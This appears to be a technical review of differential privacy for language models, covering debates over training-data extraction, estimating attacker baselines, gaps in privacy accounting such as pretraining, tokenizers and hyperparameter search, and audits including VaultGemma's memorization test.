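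A stricter definition, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "free-lunch privacy", can avoid the assumption that entries are independent. It requires a procedure to give similar results for any two datasets, however different. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that this limits what the result reveals about each entry under any distribution of the data, whereas ordinary differential privacy does so when the entries are independent. But a language model trained under free-lunch privacy on English text would have to resemble one trained on French text, so it would be of little use.

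*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several intermediate definitions, including Pufferfish privacy, Bayesian differential privacy and coupled-worlds privacy. Under coupled-worlds privacy, a developer states which data distributions are plausible and compares the real result with one computed without a given person's record. Such definitions can fit a small survey well, but nobody can describe in any detail how the documents in trillions of tokens of web text depend on one another.

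The causal reading is enough for a developer deciding whether to include one document, because the developer needs to know what that document adds. It is not enough for the customer, who wants the card number to stay private whichever document it might come from.

### The 2026 dispute over extraction

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that indistinguishability is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. They use "indistinguishability" to mean that observers can hardly tell whether a record was in the training data, either because differential privacy guarantees it or because membership tests fail. In August, Che and colleagues replied that differential privacy does prevent extraction as long as the secret is hard enough to guess. The two groups disagree less than these conclusions suggest.

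Both teams accept that extraction concerns an absolute probability. Liu and colleagues stress that releasing text can cause harm even when the text is not secret. A model may infringe copyright by printing a famous book, even if many other models would also print it. Che and colleagues likewise measure an attacker's actual success rate, although in their game the attacker does not know the secret.

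Differential privacy limits the probability of producing protected text only relative to a baseline. Indistinguishability alone therefore does not prevent a private procedure from producing such text. For example, a program that ignores its training data and always prints the same famous passage satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, yet anyone can extract the passage from it.

Liu and colleagues' own proof is less direct. For δ = 0, it compares the largest possible advantage in a membership test, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), with a limit on the probability of extraction, e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/κ). The extraction limit is larger whenever κ is above (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which never exceeds one third. For example, with ε = 1 and κ = 50%, the largest membership advantage is 0.46 and the extraction limit is 0.73.

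But these figures measure different things. The membership advantage is the gain over random guessing as a share of the largest possible gain, while 0.73 is a probability that includes the 0.5 the attacker started with. As a share of the possible gain, the extraction figure is also 0.46. The proof shows that the probability of extraction can be high even when the advantage is small, but that probability comes largely from the attacker's 0.5 baseline.

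#### Where the teams disagree

Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate measure of extraction risk. Che and colleagues respond by applying their own limit in reverse. If a procedure satisfies the privacy guarantee and an attack still succeeds more often than some chosen rate, the baseline κ must have been high. For an attack on the example run to succeed more than 1% of the time, κ must be above 0.15%, or about one in 650. Every "private yet extractable" case that fits their game must therefore involve a secret that was fairly easy to guess.

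The condition that a case must fit their game matters because the two teams give the attacker different powers. Liu and colleagues call a model (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it produce any protected passage of l tokens. Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries but limit the number of final guesses. They also fix the text that comes before the secret, whereas Liu and colleagues count the passage wherever it appears. Che and colleagues point out that counting it anywhere can only make it easier to produce by chance, so the baseline is even higher.

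The game of Che and colleagues also requires that the attack not depend on the secret. This is harder to reconcile with the worst-case estimate of Liu and colleagues, which assumes an attacker who knows the whole text and adjusts the sampling settings for each token. If the correct token is the model's fifth choice, the attacker restricts sampling to the top five tokens and makes them equally likely, so the correct token has a one in five chance of being sampled. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do this without knowing the correct token.

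The effect is large for a random number. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the card number and assigns about equal probability to all ten digits at each position. The true digits will have ranks anywhere from first to tenth, and the worst-case estimate for a typical number is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the actual chance of guessing the number is 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate is therefore a cautious measure of how easily a model can be made to print a known text, but it does a poor job of measuring how much an attacker could learn.

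The claim that preventing extraction doesn't require indistinguishability is less controversial, and Che and colleagues' own experiment is a good example. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, to assign about equal probability to 256 continuations of a prompt, one of which was the secret. A membership test separated the secret from unseen text perfectly, so the model had clearly memorized it. But because the 255 decoys were about as likely as the secret, greedy decoding failed to find it, and a list of 16 guesses contained it in one of 16 trials, the rate expected from choosing 16 of the 256 at random.

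Liu and colleagues' experiments help explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether membership inference and extraction risks go together. Results from some membership tests that use only the model's confidence in a text correlated fairly well with extraction. The correlation was weaker for tests that adjust that confidence using a reference model or the text's compressibility. This adjustment removes the part of the confidence that comes from the text being predictable, but predictable text is still easy to extract.

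The texts that were easiest to extract from their fine-tuned GPT-2 included form emails and standard notices, as one would expect if the baseline is what matters. They also included highly distinctive texts, but this does not contradict Che and colleagues, because this GPT-2 had no privacy guarantee. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the training, stricter values of ε brought only limited further reductions in extraction, especially for sequences of ten tokens. This also fits the explanation based on κ, because short stretches of ordinary email are often easy to guess.

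Most private text is more predictable than a random card number but less predictable than a famous book, so the value of a privacy guarantee depends on how accurately someone can estimate κ.

### How unpredictable a secret must be

Che and colleagues' min-entropy condition for repeated text becomes simpler when only one record contains the secret. With δ = 0, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ if the min-entropy of the secret is at least

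ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ) bits.

The first term pays for what the model may reveal and the second for the attacker's guesses.

With ε = 2, one guess and a maximum risk of 1%, the secret needs about 9.5 bits (2.9 + 6.6). A random three-digit security code has just under 10 bits, so the attacker's chance is at most 0.74%. A birthday without the year has only about 8.5 bits even if all dates are equally likely, so the limit rises to 2%. Allowing ten guesses raises the requirement to about 12.9 bits, which a random four-digit PIN meets.

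These examples need δ = 0, which DP-SGD does not provide. Under the limit for Gaussian noise, the secret in the example run needs about 9.3 bits to keep the risk from one guess at 1%.

If all possible secrets are equally likely and τ is at most 50%, the condition is also necessary, because when it isn't met, some procedure with the same ε exceeds the target. For uneven distributions it can be too strict, because min-entropy depends only on the most likely secret, and using it amounts to assuming that the attacker's other guesses are equally good. Che and colleagues tested a simple counting procedure with ε = 1 on a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy. For four guesses, the entropy formula gives a baseline of up to 71%, but the four most likely secrets had a combined probability of only 35.5%. The attack succeeded 41% of the time, and the guarantee allowed up to 76%. With the same ε, the attacker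 recovered a secret drawn evenly from 1,024 possibilities about 1% of the time.

### Estimating κ for real text

A developer can calculate ρ exactly from the noise and the number of steps, but there is no comparable calculation for κ. Swanberg and colleagues, who first published their adversary-aware bounds in July 2025, estimated it for three kinds of secret:

- For random nine-digit numbers, every number has probability 10⁻⁹ by design.
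- For nine-digit numerical passwords, they assumed a Zipf distribution, in which a few passwords are extremely common. People are known to have used 123456789 about 43 million times.
- For names in Enron emails, they collected candidate names from 500 passages. They then used the original GPT-2 to score how well each name fitted the surrounding text, and converted the scores into probabilities.

They then calculated the ε that would keep an attacker's advantage (again, the gain as a share of the largest possible gain) at or below 5% for the most likely secret of each kind. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this ε was 17.8 for random numbers, 2.37 for names and 0.25 for passwords. At ε = 1, the advantage could be 24% for the most popular password, but was far below 5% for one of median popularity. A single ε therefore protects people with common secrets much less than people with rare ones.

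These results depend heavily on the assumed distributions. Under Swanberg and colleagues' formula for δ = 0, the figure of 0.25 corresponds to a baseline of about 18% for the most popular password. If that password's true share were 5%, an ε of about 0.7 would be enough. The bounds also assume that the attacker knows the exact distribution. Swanberg and colleagues note that real attackers rarely do, and leave open how the bounds change when an attacker has only an approximation.

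The attacker's uncertainty is even harder to estimate for ordinary sentences. Liu and colleagues tried three estimates for ten-token sequences from web text, each without access to the model under attack. The first treated all tokens as equally likely, the second used the overall frequency of each token, and the third used another language model given the preceding text. The first method gives about 170 bits of uncertainty for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. The third gave around 10 bits for many sequences.

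With the same model and the same noise, at ρ = 0.2, the extraction limit would be about 10⁻⁴⁷ for 170 bits of uncertainty about the text and 0.8% for 10 bits. The 10-bit estimate is more realistic, but it measures only how well one language model predicts the text. An attacker may have a better model or know something about the author, and could therefore have even less uncertainty.

κ is the probability of the most likely text. The quickest way to estimate it is to look up the probability that a language model gives to the true text, but even with a perfect model this can be too low, because another text may be more likely. Che and colleagues searched systematically for the most likely continuation of each prompt and found an exact answer for 80–87% of their test secrets. The search showed that the quick method had wrongly classed 140 of 240 secrets in one set, and 58 of 120 in another,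 as unpredictable enough.

Che and colleagues list as a limitation that κ is hard to estimate, especially when the corpus contains a lot of related text. Counting such text towards the baseline keeps the theorem correct, but somebody still has to find out how much it reveals. Liu and colleagues had made much the same objection in April, writing that a limit on the rise in probability does not translate into a concrete risk if nobody can estimate the starting probability.

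An error in κ can also matter more than a moderate change in the amount of noise. With 100,000 candidates and ρ = 0.2, the limit for the card number is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling ρ would raise the limit to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the attacker could in fact narrow the number to 10,000 candidates, the limit would be 1.2 × 10⁻³ with ρ still at 0.2.

κ can rise after training ends. If a shop leaks its receipts a year after a model's release, the number of candidates for the card number may fall from 10¹⁶ to 100,000, while the model and its ρ stay the same. The developer could then train a new model with more noise, but could not recall copies of the old one that people had already downloaded.

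## Data and steps the accounting leaves out

The ρ of 0.2 in the example run covers only the 1,000 noisy steps on a fixed collection of documents. A finished chatbot usually depends on text in other ways. Its developer may start from a model that somebody trained without noise, choose a tokenizer and settings by looking at data, train further on conversations, and let the system read files. A card number can leak through any of these while ρ stays at 0.2.

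### Private fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining

Developers of private language models commonly take a model pretrained without added noise on web text and fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the sensitive documents. The guarantee for the fine-tuning documents is sound, because the pretrained model does not depend on them. The pretraining text has no such guarantee for any finite ρ. If the card number was in that text and the original model memorized it, an attacker's baseline κ is close to 1 before fine-tuning begins.

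Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, objected to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning is differentially private, since people whose data is in the pretraining text get "absolutely no privacy". They imagined a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it has kept its promise, because the number came from the pretraining text. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorized his number, which he had once put online with some technical documents.

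GPT-2's training text included a chat log of several thousand messages whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a model's developer can still be at fault when someone else put such text online, because the model spreads the information into new settings. Someone who collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place causes fresh harm in much the same way. They also feared that such leaks would reduce public trust in differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

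The case for public pretraining is that private training works badly without it. In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) cite BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written text, for a model that turns table entries into sentences. Pretraining raised the score from 24.25 to 63.19 when the model was trained privately at ε = 8, but only from 65.73 to 69.46 when it was trained without privacy.

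Their explanation is that training has two phases. The model first has to find a good region of parameter settings, and noise easily sends it to a worse one. The second phase, improving the model within that region, tolerates more noise. They constructed tasks for which p public examples alone, or p² private examples alone at ε = 1, leave an error that does not shrink as p grows. Pretraining on the public examples and then privately fine-tuning on the rest reduces the error to roughly 1/p. The first phase of these tasks involves p⁴ parameters, too many to estimate accurately under the noise with only p² private examples. The theorem shows that public data can greatly reduce the amount of private data needed. Private training on these tasks is still possible without public data, since p⁵ private examples would be enough.

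Ganesh and colleagues agreed with all the concerns in *Position*. *Position* also questioned how far the gains carry over to sensitive data. Many benchmarks use "private" data that closely resembles the public data. For instance, all ten classes in a standard image benchmark also occur in the larger dataset used for pretraining. Hospital records may have no such counterpart on the web.

#### Measurements from 2026

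Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested whether private fine-tuning makes a model forget its pretraining text. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model, at privacy levels from ε = 0.1 to no privacy. With most methods, the number of pretraining passages the model could reproduce often stayed above 460. The exception was prefix tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains artificial inputs that precede the prompt. It lowered the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1. This reduction doesn't protect the pretraining text when the original model is available for download, because an attacker can query that model directly.

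They also tested whether pretraining weakens the protection of the fine-tuning data. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a membership test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At ε = 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 on data similar to the pretraining text and 0.73 on other data. Passages that were also in the pretraining text leaked no more than similar passages that were not.

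At ε = 0.1, the same attack had average AUCs of 0.64 and 0.61, which is more than the guarantee allows. Swapping a training text with an outside text changes two records, so it can change any probability by at most a factor of e^0.2, apart from δ. If the texts are split randomly between the two groups, the expected AUC then cannot exceed e^0.2/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.55. Some of the measured advantage must have another source, possibly the attack's reference model, which Marek and colleagues trained on a different part of the same dataset. A simpler attack that used the original Pythia as its reference scored between 0.50 and 0.52. The evidence that similar pretraining data increases leakage is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures, at least for small ε.

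### Tokenizers, filters and packing

Google trained VaultGemma with noise from the beginning, so its pretraining is protected, but the guarantee does not cover the several programs that processed the text before training.

The first omission is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a collection of text. If two pairs are tied for the last place in the vocabulary, one document can decide which enters. Anyone who sees the vocabulary then knows whether the document was in the collection, so the privacy loss is infinite, however much noise the later training adds.

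*VaultGemma* describes its tokenizer as non-private. Google uses the same tokenizer for Gemini, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists its training data as Gemini's pretraining data. The attack in that paper trains many tokenizers with and without a given dataset and looks for tokens that appear almost only when the dataset is included. It reached an AUC of 0.771 against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Larger vocabularies leaked more, and VaultGemma's has 256,000 tokens.

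This attack detects whole datasets, which is far easier than detecting one document. A string also has to be frequent to become a token, although OpenAI's vocabularies contain "davidjl", apparently a Reddit username. VaultGemma's vocabulary can't reveal the card number this way because its tokenizer always splits numbers into single digits. A developer who wants a complete proof can build the vocabulary from text outside the private dataset.

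Google also filtered the corpus to remove certain personal information, among other things. Such a filter doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if its rules for keeping or changing a document don't depend on the rest of the corpus, because adding one document then changes the filtered dataset by at most one document. A filter that keeps the million best-scoring documents can change it by two, since a new document that gets in pushes another one out. For the example run, ρ would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8, as it does under the replace-one convention. Deduplication can have a larger effect, as in the earlier example where one document changed whether two others were kept.

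Packing can cause a similar problem. VaultGemma's records are 1,024-token sequences "after sampling and packing". If a program joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, adding a 300-token email near the start shifts the text in every later sequence. The datasets with and without the email could then differ in billions of sequences, and a guarantee for datasets that differ in one sequence would not cover them. A program can prevent this by packing documents in small independent groups, so that a new email affects only its own group.

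### Hyperparameter search

Before the final run, developers try different settings, such as the learning rate, and the best choice depends on the data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) built an example with 40 data points and a classifier with one setting. Adding eight outliers changed the best value of that setting enough to reveal their presence. If a developer tunes without noise and then trains once with noise, the privacy accounting for the training run therefore omits the data's influence on the choice of settings.

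For VaultGemma, Google did seven training runs with different learning rates for each configuration it studied, and further runs of different lengths. The reported ε of 2.0 is calculated from the final run's noise, batch size and number of steps, so it doesn't account for any privacy loss from this search.

A developer can account for all the training runs by adding up their privacy losses, as for several models released from the same data. The resulting bound is large, but for a fixed number of runs no general theorem gives a much smaller one. Even if the developer releases only the best model, some procedures with δ = 0 and a loss of ε per run have a total loss of mε over m runs.

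Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar avoided this problem in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018). The developer randomly chooses the number of runs and the settings for each run from a list, then releases only the best result. If the number of runs follows a geometric distribution and each run satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 3ε-differential privacy. Papernot and Steinke lowered this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution and proved a version for zCDP. The following figures apply the zCDP version to the example run.

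| Search with runs of ρ = 0.2 | ε with 10 runs | ε with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, adding every ρ | 12.5 | 53 |
| Random number with this average, releasing only the best | 5.3 | 6.1 |

All values are at δ = 10⁻⁶, where a single run without any search has an ε of 3.5. A logarithmic distribution has the drawback of often producing very few runs. With an average of ten, 27% of searches would consist of a single run. A Poisson distribution makes the number of runs more predictable, and it gave the best trade-off in Papernot and Steinke's experiment on handwritten digits.

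Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. Liu and Talwar wrote that private tuning comes "essentially for free", whereas Papernot and Steinke warned that doubling or tripling ε could be prohibitive and suggested publishing the guarantee both with and without the search. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) found it plausible that revealing only the best run should leak less, but also constructed a case where the known bound is almost exact. The general bound therefore can't be improved much, though particular training methods may leak less.

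Tuning the learning rate hardly weakens the limit on extracting the card number. Suppose the developer picks one of seven learning rates from a list fixed in advance, by any method, even one that adds no noise. The attacker's success rate is at most the sum of the rates for seven runs, one with each setting. Each of those rates is at most 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. The same argument is useless for membership inference, where the starting probability may be one half, because the seven limits would then sum to more than 1.

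### Later training and text supplied at use

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. Each stage keeps its own guarantee if it adds noise and uses separate records, but a customer whose card number is in the pretraining data may also have typed it into a support chat. If pretraining has ρ = 0.2 and a later stage trains on that chat with ρ = 0.3, the total for the number is 0.5. If the later stage adds no noise, the accounting gives no limit for the number.

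Guarantees for these stages can also cover less than a reader might expect. The method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), used on models with up to 32 billion parameters, protects only people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Reversing a choice changes the training gradient along a single direction set by the text, so the method needs randomness only in that direction. With ε = 1 per pass through the data, someone who initially considers both choices equally likely can guess the right one at most 73% of the time after one pass. Privacy losses add up, so the limit rises to 95% after three passes.

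The definition assumes that the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers. That assumption is reasonable for public posts and machine-written summaries. If the prompts come from real customers, the definition does not protect a card number in one of them, whatever the value of ε.

Text that a model receives while in use, such as retrieved documents, uploaded files and earlier messages in a conversation, does not pass through training, so ρ does not limit whom the model can repeat it to. The model may have to copy from this text to be useful, but access controls can keep one customer's files out of another customer's session.

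Differential privacy can also cover text supplied in a prompt. Some methods, for example, put different private examples into many separate prompts and release a noisy vote on the answer. Because the system uses the private text again for every answer, ρ adds up. At ρ = 0.001 per answer, the total would reach 0.2 after 200 answers about the same documents. When differential privacy is applied during training instead, the model can answer a million prompts without increasing ρ for the training data, because its answers are post-processing.

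The company running the model also sees the user's text. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) examined 11 publicly available tools meant to protect prompts. None used differential privacy. Nearly half recommended running a model locally, and the others removed sensitive words or relied on protected hardware. *Position* pointed out that private training can increase users' exposure, because if only a very large model remains accurate under noise, people may have to send their text to a remote server instead of using a smaller model on their own device.

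### Guarantees for designated secrets

Hiding a whole document may be unnecessary if only sixteen digits in it are sensitive. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a list of secrets instead. Its example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software and doesn't want every employee to learn every trading strategy.

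The developer lists the secrets and marks which documents contain each one. For each secret j, the developer also sets pⱼ, the highest chance that any candidate has of being right before training, and rⱼ, the highest acceptable chance that an attacker names the right candidate afterwards. Two datasets count as neighbours for secret j if they differ only in what the marked documents reveal about it.

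This handles repeated text better than the ρ of 0.2 for one document. If ten documents contain the card number and the developer has marked them all, rⱼ already accounts for all ten, with no separate group calculation. The developer can also set a stricter limit for a card number than for an internal project name. However, the guarantee treats the existence of the secret, and the list of documents that contain it, as public. It does not cover other private facts in those documents, or secrets the developer has not listed.

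To meet the targets, the method gives each document a weight between 0 and 1. It maximizes the total weight while capping the combined weight of the documents that share a secret, then samples documents in proportion to their weights. In a test on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, 100,000 moderately rare words served as the secrets. The weighting cut the required noise to about an eighth and lowered the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with unweighted training that met the same targets for the same secrets. These figures therefore measure the benefit of limiting repetition, not what a developer gains by giving up protection for whole documents.

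The limit can be loose. The team calculated rⱼ from the average privacy loss because the exact calculation became numerically unstable for secrets with around 100 copies. In the example run, the average loss is 0.2, and this method gives a limit of 0.65% for a single copy of the card number. The limit from ρ, which also restricts rare large losses, is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Ganesh and colleagues say that identifying the secrets is perhaps the hardest part. No search pattern would reveal that "the thing on Tuesday" refers to Bob's surgery. They also justify the weaker promise by assuming that the company owns the secrets it is risking, but a bank's secrets can include details about its customers, who do not decide which of those details go on the list.

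### Facts from many records, and copyright

A model can harm someone without reproducing any text about them. It may learn from thousands of medical articles that a certain drug treats a certain illness. An employer who knows an employee's prescription could then ask the model what the drug is for. As in Dwork's example of Terry Gross's height, limiting any one record's influence does not prevent this.

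Copyright looks similar to privacy because the visible failure in both cases is that the model prints text it should not, and the same extraction tests serve as evidence. If an obscure poem occurs in only one training record, a small ρ means that the model is hardly more likely to print the poem than a model trained without it. That would be useful evidence that the model has not copied the poem.

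The argument does not cover famous passages that many records quote. Even a single copy of a novel is a problem, because a 100,000-word novel fills more than 100 of VaultGemma's sequences, and its characters and plot, which copyright can also protect, appear in most of them.

In other respects, differential privacy is too strict. Copyright leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, allows some quotation, and lets owners sell licences. DP-SGD limits what a model learns from a licensed encyclopedia just as much as from a pirated novel. Copyright also applies whether or not the text is secret.

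Some disputes are about training on the text, regardless of what the model later outputs. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had unlawfully trained its models on Reddit users' data. Adding noise to the gradients would not address that complaint.

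## What tests of privately trained models show

A developer can calculate ρ = 0.2 for the example run without attacking the model. The calculation assumes that the program clips every gradient and adds the full amount of noise, and a bug in either step would make it wrong. An audit tests the trained model instead. The tester inserts random strings, called canaries, into the training data and measures how often an attack recovers or detects them.

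The measured success gives a lower bound on the true privacy loss, whereas ρ is an upper bound. If an attack succeeds often, the loss must be large. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Solving the extraction limit for ρ gives the smallest value that is consistent with a success rate s above the baseline κ:

ρ ≥ (√ln(1/κ) − √ln(1/s))².

Suppose a tester plants 1,000 random four-digit codes, each in its own document, and an attack with one guess per code recovers 5% of them. A random guess would succeed with probability 10⁻⁴, so ρ must be at least about 1.7, and a claim of ρ = 0.2 would be wrong. A careful tester would use the lower end of a confidence interval for the recovery rate, which makes the bound slightly smaller.

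No such test could confirm the limit for the card number, so only the proof supports it. If an attack recovers none of 1,000 planted card numbers, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 0.3%. That bound is about 160 billion times the limit of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### Canaries that are easy to guess

Recovering a canary does not prove that the model leaked it if the attacker could have guessed it. With ten equally likely candidates, an attack on the example run could succeed 32% of the time and still be consistent with ρ = 0.2.

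Che and colleagues measured this effect with Pythia-410m, which they fine-tuned privately at ε = 4. Their canaries were passages that the original model had written, so they resembled ordinary text. A 10% success rate with one guess would contradict ε = 4 only if a canary had at least about 9.1 bits of min-entropy. Guessing without the private model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below that threshold and none of the 39 above it. With so few canaries above the threshold, the true rate there could be as high as 7.4%.

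The private model revealed no canaries in either group. If it had produced a third of the easy ones, an auditor might have reported a serious leak, even though guessing alone would have produced as many.

The same problem affects reports of personal data recovered from privately trained models. According to Swanberg and colleagues, earlier researchers were able to extract sensitive data from these models mainly because the surrounding text implied it, similar data appeared elsewhere in the dataset, or the data was easy to guess. All three raise κ, so these attacks can succeed without breaking the guarantee, even though they may harm the person whose name is revealed.

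### Attacks that approach the limit

Some experiments test how much a private model can leak by making the attacker's task easy. In 2022, Stock and colleagues trained a model on a secret ten-digit number. Every training step used only that number, and only 100 parameters mattered, one for each possible digit at each position.

With a noise multiplier of 2.875, a typical model gave the number a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for a blind guess. This probability commonly varied by a factor of four or five between training runs. The average, which came close to the Rényi limit, was therefore higher than the typical value.

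This attack used only the finished model, while the attacks on image classifiers that matched the limit also used the gradients from every training step. A finished model can therefore leak almost as much as the limit allows, at least when it has nothing else to learn.

Swanberg and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, using 100 canaries. Each canary had two invented tokens, an identifier and a secret with ten possible values. All ten values were equally likely in one version, while in the others their probabilities followed the uneven frequencies of real passwords or of names in the Enron emails. The attacker knew the identifier and the probabilities, and combined them with the trained model's predictions.

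The team also calculated how well an ideal attack on Gaussian noise would do. When all secrets were equally likely, this attack almost reached their theoretical limit. The attack on GPT-2 came close to the ideal at ε = 1, where even an ideal attacker gains little, and at ε = 100, where the noise hides very little, but it fell well short at ε = 10. One likely reason is that the limit covers everything the training steps reveal, while the attacker saw only the final parameters. GPT-2 may have learned some canaries early in training and then forgotten them.

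In this experiment, Swanberg and colleagues used invented tokens with realistic probabilities to stand in for real names in emails, because earlier audits had needed invented tokens to get meaningful results against private models. Their figures show how uneven probabilities affect leakage, but are less useful for estimating how often an attacker would recover a real name.

### Tests that found nothing

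In larger models with ordinary training text, attacks usually recover nothing once the developer adds noise. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same attacks would have worked without the noise and whether the limit on extraction was low enough for the test to contradict it.

Stock and colleagues' other experiment, with GPT-2 and the 16-digit card number, ran for 186,000 steps. Each ordinary record entered about 52 batches, while a canary made 280 times as frequent as other text entered about 14,600 batches. The team compared the canary's leakage with the limit for one ordinary record, but that limit does not directly apply to such a frequent canary, and the appropriate limit under the k² rule would be far higher.

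The leakage stayed below even the one-record limit. This suggests that GPT-2 leaked much less than it could have. But the team tested only one attack, which looked at the probability GPT-2 gave the number after the known opening words. They also assumed that retraining GPT-2 would hardly change that probability, whereas the limit is an average over many training runs.

Noor and colleagues made 9,600 extraction attempts at ε = 5, and all failed. However, items that appeared only once in the training data rarely leaked even without noise, so the failures to extract those items are weak evidence that noise helped.

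The failures at 20 and 50 copies are much better evidence, because ordinary training often leaked those items. But they cannot test the limit, because the guarantee at ε = 5 allows complete recovery of text with that many copies. The attacks again found nothing in a further test at ε = 3, 5 and 8, and a membership test did no better than chance. The experiment therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer ε = 3 to ε = 8, even though the guarantees differ greatly.

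#### Which settings could have revealed a violation

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m at privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to 16, with up to eight copies of each canary. In all 28 private settings, the memorization score was within 0.006 of zero, and no extraction succeeded. Without private training, the score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight.

Most of these settings could not have revealed a violation. For one copy, the guarantee caps the score at about tanh(ε/2), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and more than 0.96 at ε = 4. Even the model trained without privacy scored only 0.007 with one copy, so no plausible result would have exceeded those caps.

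Che and colleagues therefore selected eight settings in which the cap was at most 0.2 and also more than three times the measurement's standard error. The measured score did not exceed the cap in any of them. In the strictest setting, with ε = 0.05 and one copy, the cap was 0.025 and the measured score was −0.0058, with a standard error of 0.0030.

Even these eight settings vary in how much they test. The table below compares the caps at ε = 0.05 with the scores from training without privacy.

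| Copies | Cap at ε = 0.05 | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.552 |

If a bug had removed the noise entirely, the model would probably still have passed with one or two copies. The score would have exceeded the cap only with four or eight copies. The experiment is a useful check on the program at very strict privacy levels, but it gives little evidence about whether the caps at ordinary values of ε are close to what a language model leaks.

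### VaultGemma's memorization test

Google ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma, using about one million samples of its training data spread evenly over the different sources, with prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports that the team detected no exact matches and no approximate matches within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model showed some memorization in the same test, including Gemma 2, which used the same data mixture and a similar training recipe.

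Finding nothing in a million samples means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate for such samples is below about three in a million. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 12.7 billion training sequences, as many as 38,000 could still be extractable.

For random secrets, the proof is far stronger than this test, because the Rényi limit keeps the average number of card numbers recovered from the whole corpus to at most 0.00025. The test is more informative about ordinary prose, which can be so predictable that the limit does not rule out frequent extraction.

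#### A model that learns less

VaultGemma also performs worse than comparable models without privacy. A model that has learned less can reproduce less of its training text, so poor learning in general might explain some of the missing memorization. The figures in the next table are percentages. The first three rows come from Google's benchmarks and the last two from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026).

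| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The gap is largest for trivia, which requires recalling particular facts.

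Ramesh and colleagues gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model split the result into claims and checked them against the original. The science articles all dated from after 2020, so GPT-2, released in 2019, could not have trained on them. VaultGemma probably had, yet its claims were correct about as often as GPT-2's. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice its size, scored 50.3%.

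But poor learning does not fully explain the absence of memorization. GPT-2 does about as well as VaultGemma on several of these tests, yet it memorized Peter W.'s phone number. The comparison is rough because the models differ in data and training methods as well as privacy.

#### Rare facts and rare secrets

Private training adds noise that keeps a model from learning rare facts as well as rare secrets. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which appeared up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With noise, at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, including those it had seen 900 times in total.

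These facts resemble canaries, so the result also shows how well noise can suppress repeated secrets, as it did with Noor and colleagues' 50 copies. But the developer cannot keep the capitals and lose only the phone numbers, because DP-SGD treats both the same way.

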